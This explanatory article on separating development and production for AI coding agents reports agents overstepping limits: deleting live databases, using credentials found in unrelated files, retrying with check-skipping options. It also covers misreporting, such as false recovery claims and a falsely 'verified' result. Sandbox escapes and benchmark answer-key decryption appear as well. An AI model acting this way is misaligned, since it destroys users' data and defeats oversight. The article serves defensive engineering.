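# Production and development environments for AI coding agents: blast radius, credentials and shared branches

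## What are development and production environments, and what can a coding agent reach in each?

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by running commands, editing files and calling online services in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, all of which can run on a developer's own computer. The software they work on usually exists in several copies. Developers write and try changes in one copy, customers use another, and many organisations keep at least one more for testing changes before release. Most teams let an agent work fairly freely in the developers' copy but restrict or block its access to the customers' copy, because a mistake that takes a few minutes to fix in a developer's copy can lose thousands of people's data if it happens in the one customers use.

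### From a laptop to the live system

Suppose a developer at an online bookshop wants to let customers attach a delivery note to an order. She starts in her development environment, a copy of the system where people write and try changes. Each development environment normally serves one developer or one agent. Hers is on her laptop and contains the shop's code and a small database of invented customers. The change needs a new box on the order form and a new column in the orders table, so she writes a migration (a script that changes a database's structure) and runs it on her own database. If she gets it wrong, she deletes the database and starts again.

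She does this on a branch, a separate line of the code's history. When the change seems to work, she pushes (uploads) the branch to the server that holds the team's code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another that colleagues can review before the merge. The push also starts the deployment pipeline, often called CI/CD, which automatically tests code and may later release it. Once the tests pass and a colleague approves, she merges her work into the default branch, the shared branch that everyone else builds on.

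The pipeline then installs the merged code in staging, a copy of the live system used for testing. Staging should resemble the live system closely enough to reveal problems that don't appear on a laptop. For example, a migration that takes a second on forty invented orders may lock up a table with four million real ones. Replit, whose online platform lets people build apps with an agent, offers a temporary equivalent, an isolated copy of production where the user can try a database change before publishing it. The last environment is production, the live system and data that customers or colleagues depend on.

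Many small projects skip staging. In some setups, merging into the default branch releases the code straight to customers, so a push to that branch can change production.

Often just a setting separates one environment from another. An app on Replit finds its database through a variable called DATABASE_URL in both development and production, and only the value differs. Under Replit's older database system, copying an app also copied that value, so the original app, the copy and the published versions of both all connected to the same database. Replit shut those shared databases down in June 2026.

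### How an agent comes by its access

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex turns that text into action. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

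When the harness runs a command, the operating system starts a process under the user's account, whether a model wrote the command or a person typed it. The process gets access to that account's files, its network routes and any credentials within reach. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves a caller's identity to a service. Developers accumulate credentials, such as a key for uploading code, a token for the cloud provider or a database password in a forgotten configuration file. Each credential has a scope, the set of resources and operations that it permits, which may be as narrow as reading a single repository or as broad as deleting any server the company rents.

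An agent that a developer starts in her own shell has the same access she does, unless something restricts it. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." GitHub warns that Copilot CLI, with automatic approval on, has the same access to files as the user and can run any shell command the user can, without asking first. Approval settings determine when the agent stops to ask, but they don't change what the account can do. A sandbox does reduce the agent's access, because it sets a boundary outside the model that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach.

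An agent can run without a person's access. GitHub also sells a cloud agent that works on hosted machines and can push to only one branch. It cannot run git commands directly, and a human has to review its pull requests, which it cannot approve or merge itself. The two products differ in reach because they receive different access.

For these reasons, saying that an agent is "in development" can be misleading. The bookshop developer's agent runs on a laptop, in a folder of unfinished code, on a task about delivery notes. If her cloud key also grants admin access to the live database, the agent can reach production from that folder.

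### Blast radius

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one mistake or compromise can affect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines it more precisely as every resource and effect an agent can reach before it needs new authorisation. The agent's effective access determines the blast radius. This access consists of its credentials, file permissions and network routes, the tools it can call, the tokens others have delegated to it, and any service that will act on its behalf.

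On this definition, an agent's task and instructions don't affect its blast radius. The delivery-note agent with a key to the live database has that database in its blast radius, even if the developer wrote "never touch production" at the top of the prompt. The warning may well make a bad command less likely, but it doesn't remove any of the agent's access.

An agent's blast radius includes indirect access, which is easy to overlook. An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do so by assuming a backup administrator's role or fetching a stored administrator token. Read access matters too. Jarmak points out that anything an identity can read may leave through the model's output, and restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. One advantage of defining blast radius by access is that people can test it by attempting a forbidden write with the agent's identity and checking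 that the database itself blocks it.

The usual way to reduce the blast radius is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Jarmak adds a time limit, so that access ends when it is no longer needed. However, one organisation, whose account of a year of internal agents Jarmak summarises, reported that overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from a partial view of the system, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. This single self-report doesn't show how common either problem is, but it suggests deciding on read and write access separately. For example, an agent diagnosing a failed release can be allowed to read the logs, the configuration and the running version, but not to change them.

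### How likely, and how bad

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of the article such access was routine there.

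A hypothetical example shows why the two parts need separate treatment. Suppose an agent issues a badly wrong destructive command once in 100,000 commands, and runs 500 commands on each of 200 working days. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is about 63 per cent. Halving the error rate lowers the chance to about 39 per cent, which is a real improvement but still too high a risk to take with a customer database. The error could take five minutes to fix or destroy a company's records, depending on which environment the command affects.

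The likelihood is also hard to predict. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, sometimes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A limit on damage, if it holds, does not depend on anyone having predicted the path.

### One command in four places

Developers often delete and recreate databases. Prisma's *reset*, a reference page for a popular database toolkit, documents a command that does this in version 7. The command drops the database (or clears it, where the environment forbids dropping), creates a new one with the same name, applies every migration again and runs the scripts that load starting data. Prisma marks the command as for development only, but the command takes its target from a configuration file, and an optional flag skips the confirmation prompt.

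Resetting a development database on a laptop is routine. GitLab's *Troubleshooting and debugging the database*, a page for developers at the code-hosting company, gives times for an equivalent reset of about one minute for an empty database and about four minutes to add sample data. A reset matters even less in a disposable container, a temporary isolated environment that the user throws away after the task.

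GitLab also measured the damage from a production accident that involved no AI. On 31 January 2017 an engineer meant to remove an empty data directory on one database server but ran the removal on a different one, according to GitLab's account the next day (GitLab, 2017). He noticed after a second or two, but by the time he stopped it, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained. The regular backups were not working, according to InfoQ (2017), and the site came back roughly 18 hours later. By chance an engineer had taken a snapshot six hours before the deletion, and without it GitLab would have lost even more data. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that all database changes between 17:20 and midnight UTC were permanently lost, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

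| Where the command lands | Who is affected | Can anyone undo it? | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | Nobody beyond the current task | A fresh container replaces it | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Developer's laptop | One developer | Yes, except for test data made by hand | About 1 minute for an empty database, about 4 to add sample data (GitLab) |
| Staging | Testers, and colleagues waiting for a release | Usually, from scripts or a new copy of the data | Minutes to many hours, depending on the amount of data |
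| Production | Customers and the staff who serve them | Only as far as a working backup allows | About 18 hours in the 2017 case, with more than six hours of changes lost for good (GitLab) |

The container and staging times are rough estimates. The 2017 case is a bad one because three kinds of backup had failed. GitLab now stores a daily full copy of the database and a running log of changes, so engineers can restore it to a chosen moment. The production row looks better with these backups, though customers still lose the service during a restore.

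An agent's own undo function does not help in any of the four rows. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic says these checkpoints cover only file changes and cannot reverse actions on databases, online services or deployments.

Toolmakers have tried to make destructive database commands safer. Since version 5, Rails, a framework for web applications, has stored a label in each database that records its environment. As BigBinary, a software consultancy, shows, a destructive command against a database labelled as production stops with an error unless the user sets an override. In August 2025, Prisma added a check that blocks certain coding agents from forcing a reset until a person consents. The check doesn't consider which database is being reset, so it blocks resets of throwaway and live databases alike.

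Prisma 8 went further and removed the reset command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues on Prisma's behalf that these disasters are failures of tools more than of agents, because the tools offered the catastrophic option and sometimes recommended it. The argument has some merit, although Prisma is selling the remedy. Removing the command makes a wipe less likely, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius, which depends on the credentials. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command they permit.

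### Rules that predate AI

Organisations separated development from production long before language models became a concern. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard for the US state of Georgia, requires production to be logically or physically separate from development and testing, with different passwords for each. Its stated aim is to reduce both inadvertent and unauthorised changes. ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international catalogue of security controls, covered the separation of development, testing and operational environments in its 2013 edition. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), keeps this as control 8.31.

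*SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for least privilege, which means allowing only the access that assigned tasks require. This applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits coding agents. Another control, separation of duties, divides functions among different people or roles so that nobody can abuse their access without an accomplice.

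An optional refinement in the same catalogue forbids chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who starts it. An agent in a developer's shell complies, since it runs with exactly her privileges. It can still break the main rule, for example if those privileges include a key to the live database and its task is only to add a delivery note to an order form.

Georgia's standard can open such a gap because it lets developers into production for troubleshooting, provided that someone records and monitors what they do. That exception makes sense for a person who logs in, fixes one fault and leaves. But if the developer starts an agent during the session, the agent also has that access until the session ends.

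## What happened when coding agents reached production, and why did they act?

In the best-documented accidents, the agent could already reach the live system before it did anything wrong. Replit had connected its agent to a customer's live database by default. Engineers at Amazon reportedly let a coding tool use their own permissions. An agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found a working key in a file unrelated to its task, and a developer working on a personal project gave the agent access directly. Most information about these cases comes from customers who lost data or vendors defending their products, so the source of each claim matters.

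### Replit: a freeze that existed only in writing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit for SaaStr, the business-software community he founded. He was vibe coding, which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports more than 100 hours of work over nine days. By then the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

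The platform gave the agent access to production. Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's news report *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr admits it had never thought the preview and development databases would be the same.

Lemkin had declared a code and action freeze, and the project's instruction file told the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. SaaStr also reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

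During the freeze, some database queries came back empty. The agent then ran a project script that pushes changes to the database, and the records disappeared. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin later called the project a demo app, though with real data, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

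The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A model writes such an account afterwards, when asked what went wrong, and it may not match whatever produced the command. Fortune quotes the agent as saying "I destroyed months of work in seconds", but the project was nine days old. The command, the shared database and the missing records are much better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company then began to separate development and production databases.

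### Kiro: two accounts of one outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let it make certain changes to a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them, treating the tools as an extension of that person. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. These details come from The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

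Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. Neither side reports any lost data, so the damage was that some customers in mainland China temporarily could not use the tool.

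The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The newspaper's sources say the agent chose to delete the environment, while Amazon explains why it was able to. In remarks reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is surely right about that, since a person with that role could have deleted the environment too. Its remark that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" is harder to accept if the tool itself chose deletion as the best course, an allegation Amazon does not address in its statement.

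Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a second outage. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if an internal system failed and Amazon does not count it as part of AWS. Outsiders can't settle this, because the internal review of the December outage is not public.

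After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Peer review is an ordinary remedy for user error, so The Decoder seems too quick to argue that adding such safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with a diagnosis of user error. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* more usefully points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

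A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages of Amazon's shopping site and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared from the document before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

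### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, on Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It had no credential for that, so it searched for one and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the production database and its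 volume-level backups were gone in nine seconds.

The agent later said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments. That explanation has the same weakness as the one from Replit's agent, but it at least fits the sequence of events.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

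Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points, the first of which is the token's scope. Crane says that nothing warned him how much the token could do, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the token had account-wide access but that narrower scopes existed. He concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane therefore appears to be wrong that no narrower token was available, but Railway largely accepts his complaint about the missing warning.

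The second difference is in how much data was recovered. Crane wrote while PocketOS was still running on the three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab reports, at most some days later, that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data. He explains that the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, plus any work needed to merge the records they had rebuilt by hand.

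Railway's API made things worse because it deleted volumes immediately, whereas users who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Later retellings are less reliable. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. The mistake matters because the case centres on the token's supposed purpose (managing domains) and what it could actually do.

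### Opus 5: a live database in the wrong slot

Three months later, an anonymous developer posted on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a database within ten minutes of starting work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the opening of the post and dates the event to 28 July 2026. The fullest retelling is a Russian news report, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault").

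While reworking comparison pages on a personal website, the developer connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase. The developer also allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The developer granted this access on purpose, so the agent did not need to find a stray key.

The agent ran *prisma migrate diff*, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the project's migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.

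All 22 tables were affected. Antipov says the lost data included almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

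The only source for this case is an anonymous post, but the mechanism is plausible. Prisma had already added a check on agents that force a database reset, but the agent used a different command, whose name suggests only a comparison.

### From stories to numbers

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the site's live network, services and database, including years of course data. Nolan traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

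In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reported deleted files. OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model had tried to point the variable that normally names the user's home folder at a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder itself. These cases occurred in full-access mode, without a sandbox. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) also reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted.

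Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it has a reason to look for such cases. A bigger limitation is that the collection can't show how often accidents happen, because that requires a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people rarely report those. The cases establish that this kind of damage is not limited to one company, but they don't support any estimate of the risk to one team.

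### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The company identified them while building an automatic reviewer for its coding agent.

The first is an overeager action, a step the agent takes to help with the task without the user's authorisation. The agent understands the goal but pursues it by, for example, using a credential it happened to find or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic says these actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving that has gone past a boundary.

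An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the blast radius of an action, perhaps because it believes that a shared resource exists only for testing or that someone else's branch is its own.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a file, web page or other content that the agent reads, to redirect it from the user's task. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

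No source suggests that an attacker was involved in the cases above. In most of them, the agent was overeager and also made an honest mistake.

| Case | What the person had asked for | Step that went beyond it | Apparent mistake about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes during the freeze | Pushing a change to the database | That the database was already empty |
| Kiro | Certain changes to a system | Deleting and recreating the environment, if the newspaper's sources are right | None reported |
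| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | Searching for a token and deleting a volume | That the deletion would affect staging only |
| Opus 5 | Repairs to the database's structure and content | None that is obvious, since the developer had allowed such commands | That the live database was a scratch copy |
| Grigorev | Updates to a website | Unclear | That the live system was safe to delete |

An agent that tends to overstep can be taught, or made, to ask first. Asking helps less when the agent has made an honest mistake, because its question will repeat the mistake. If the PocketOS agent had asked "May I delete this broken staging volume?", a busy developer might well have agreed.

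Anthropic's internal incident log includes three milder examples of the same behaviour. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In the third, an agent attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

The company also gives adapted examples from the log that show more of what the user asked for. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent built a pattern that matched branches on the server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was. A third agent hit an authentication error and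 began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In a fourth case, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

In each example, a sensible route leads from the request to the action. An experienced colleague might take the same first steps, but would probably hesitate before touching something that belongs to other people. Abdelwahab observes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when an interface treats them identically, while an agent may not know the difference or may misunderstand it.

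The false statements from Replit's agent could be a sign of misalignment, but a model that makes things up would be enough to explain them. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, and heise online reports Lemkin's complaint that it had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and test reports. That behaviour is a serious problem whatever its cause, but it's hard to see what goal the agent could have served by insisting that recovery was impossible. Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would probably have happened if he had known the tool better, except that he would have challenged that claim. The Opus 5 agent, by contrast, volunteered that it had destroyed the database.

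### What model developers have measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, warns in its section on data-destructive actions that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask commands that wipe files or overwrite history.

The company had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also wrote a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A review of the card, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes a rise in the scores from 66 to 76 per cent, followed by a further increase. The training seems to work, but a test built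 around conflicting edits can't measure how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use, and it concerns files on a branch more than live databases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI attributed this to the model's eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions, which treated anything not explicitly and unambiguously forbidden as allowed.

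Hyrax (2026), a company blog, repeats three of the card's examples from internal testing. In the first, Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was asked to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It did not find them where it looked and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. In the second, it found credentials in a hidden local cache and used them without permission. In the third, it updated a research document to say that a calculation had been verified when no such result existed. The first two examples resemble the Grigorev and PocketOS cases. OpenAI published the examples on 26 June 2026, weeks before users began to complain about deleted files.

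OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Such actions include losing data, using excessive access and getting round controls. Browsing and office work only partly overlap with a coding agent's work.

To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic gathered 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions, each of which someone had refused or flagged afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The small number is mildly reassuring, but it cannot be used to calculate a rate because Anthropic does not say how many sessions it searched, and actions that nobody noticed are missing.

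These results suggest that overeager actions are uncommon, that training can reduce them, and that a new model can be worse than the last one. They don't show how likely a team's own agent is to issue a destructive command against its live system, because that depends too much on the access the team has granted.

### Do written instructions suffice?

On Replit, Lemkin had a declared freeze, a rule in the instruction file and eleven warnings in capitals. At PocketOS, Crane had safety rules in the project's configuration, in addition to Cursor's own instructions to the model. Both agents broke the rules anyway. Both could describe those rules afterwards, so they had evidently received them.

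These failures show that instructions aren't sufficient, but they don't show that instructions are useless. The cases became known because the instructions failed, and there is no matching record of the times an agent read "ask before deleting" and asked. OpenAI added prompting to its coding tool so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user, presumably because prompting helps.

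Part of the reason is that models are probabilistic, as Anthropic points out. A rule in a prompt therefore makes some actions less likely but doesn't change what the agent can access.

A written rule also has to cover the case at hand, and people write rules about the dangers they have in mind. One rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to Crane prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's interface is far more destructive than anything that rule covers, but it isn't a command in git, the program that keeps a code's history. A sensible person would extend the rule to cover the deletion, and the agent did so only after the damage was done. A model that assumes it may do whatever nobody has forbidden, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6, will treat any gap in the wording as permission.

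Better wording does not help with honest mistakes either. An agent trying to obey "never touch production" can still destroy the production database if it mistakes the production volume for a staging one. The Opus 5 agent would have needed a rule about which address goes in which slot of one Prisma command, and hardly anyone would think to write that rule before the accident.

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the services that carry out deletions. He is right about this, as Lemkin's freeze shows, although he has an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers and leaves out his own company's part in keeping a powerful token in a readable file. A company can normally enforce a freeze by having its servers refuse new releases until a given date. SaaStr found that a true freeze was "simply impossible" to enforce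 on Replit at the time, so the freeze depended entirely on the agent's compliance.

Software restrictions can fail too. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the tool enforced its planning mode.

### Will better models remove the problem?

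Users reported these incidents with both smaller models and the most capable ones. Lemkin's agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4, apparently because it was cheaper and faster than the larger Opus 4. Crane anticipated the objection that he should have used a better model and stressed that his was the most capable and expensive on offer. The Reddit developer complained that "dumb models" had built the whole site without ever wiping the database, but the newest one destroyed it in ten minutes.

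Three anecdotes can't establish a trend, and the Reddit comparison is weaker than it seems because it's unclear from the post whether the older models had the same access. The test results are a better guide. They show a step back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and real progress from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, so a team that upgrades can't assume the new model is more careful than the old one.

More capable models also fail in different ways. Anthropic has observed that they err less often but find more unexpected routes to a goal. In its own tests, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. None of this required ill will towards the user, and a weaker model would have given up or made some obvious error much earlier. The agent's search for a token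 at PocketOS was somewhat similar. A less capable agent might have stopped at the credential mismatch and reported that it was stuck, which would have been the best outcome available that Friday.

People also tend to use a model differently as it improves. Grigorev wrote that by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If a team adopts a model that makes half as many destructive errors per command, but trusts it with three times as many commands, the team should expect 50 per cent more such errors.

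## How does a sandbox confine an agent, and what does it leave exposed?

On a developer's computer, the operating system usually enforces an agent's sandbox, so the boundary doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Why the boundary holds

A program can't open a file or a network connection on its own. It has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the rules for that process and either carries out the request or returns an error. The prompt and the model's reasons for running the command don't affect this check. If the rules forbid writing to a folder, the write fails whether the agent is overeager, mistaken about the folder or following an attacker's instructions. The same limits apply to any programs that the command starts.

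Rules that match the text of a command are much easier to evade than rules the kernel enforces. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that evaded a ban on the git command by calling git's functions from a Python script. A kernel rule against writing to the repository would stop both methods, because it applies to the write itself. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

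This guarantee holds only if the kernel has no flaw that lets a process escape, the settings are correct, and no program outside the sandbox carries out forbidden actions on the agent's behalf. Claude Code makes a deliberate exception to the last condition. As of October 2026, if a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside, normally only with the user's approval. However, a standing rule that allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. Users can turn this exception off.

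### From process sandbox to virtual machine

| Form | What enforces the boundary | What the agent can typically still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The computer's own kernel, through Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux | Most files on the computer for reading, and the project folder for writing |
| Container | The host computer's kernel, which gives the agent a separate file system and process list | Everything inside the container, including any shared folders and credentials |
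| gVisor container | gVisor, a layer that handles most of the agent's requests before they reach the host's kernel | In claude.ai, a temporary file system on Anthropic's servers |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, a program that runs a second operating system with its own kernel | The files inside the machine and any folders the user shares with it |

A process sandbox runs the agent's commands on the user's normal system but blocks particular operations. Seatbelt applies a profile of permitted operations to a process. Bubblewrap starts a process with a restricted view of the file system and can cut it off from the network, while seccomp limits which system calls the process can make. Process sandboxes start quickly and need little setup, but they usually let commands read many files. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost every file on the computer, including files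 that hold credentials.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full access when they are on the same machine. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Codex's local sandbox was on by default in May 2026.

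A container can hold the whole agent, including its file tools and add-ons. The agent sees the container's file system instead of the user's, though developers normally share the project folder with it. Containers share the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a process escape. A more ordinary risk is putting too much inside the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

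gVisor reduces the number of requests that reach the host's kernel directly, which gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit the kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product. That code never touches the user's computer, and the file system it uses lasts for one session.

A dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of these options, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The company uses one for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work whose users can't be expected to judge shell commands. The machine can access only the folder the user selected and a settings folder on the host. Users can make a shared folder read-only, or allow reading and writing but not deletion. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the machine, and any startup failure made Cowork unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the part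 that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside.

The type of sandbox determines how hard it is for an agent to escape, but the blast radius also depends on what is inside the sandbox. A virtual machine that gives the agent write access to a company's only customer database protects that database less than a process sandbox that blocks writes to it.

### One command in workspace-write mode

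Codex recommends a sandbox mode called workspace-write for projects under version control. The details here come from OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026. Suppose the bookshop developer's agent, still working on delivery notes, runs a setup script with several steps.

The script first writes a new migration into the project folder. This succeeds because the folder is part of the workspace, the area where the agent may write. The workspace also includes the computer's temporary folder, so the script can write a log there. Next, the script reads a settings file in the developer's home folder. This works too, because the mode restricts writing much more than reading (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*).

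The script then tries to install a git hook, a program that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. The write fails because hooks normally live in the project's .git folder, which Codex makes read-only along with .codex and .agents, even though all three are inside the workspace. A hook installed by the agent could run later with the developer's full access, perhaps the next time she makes a commit herself. Anthropic cites this kind of escape as its reason for protecting similar files in Claude Code.

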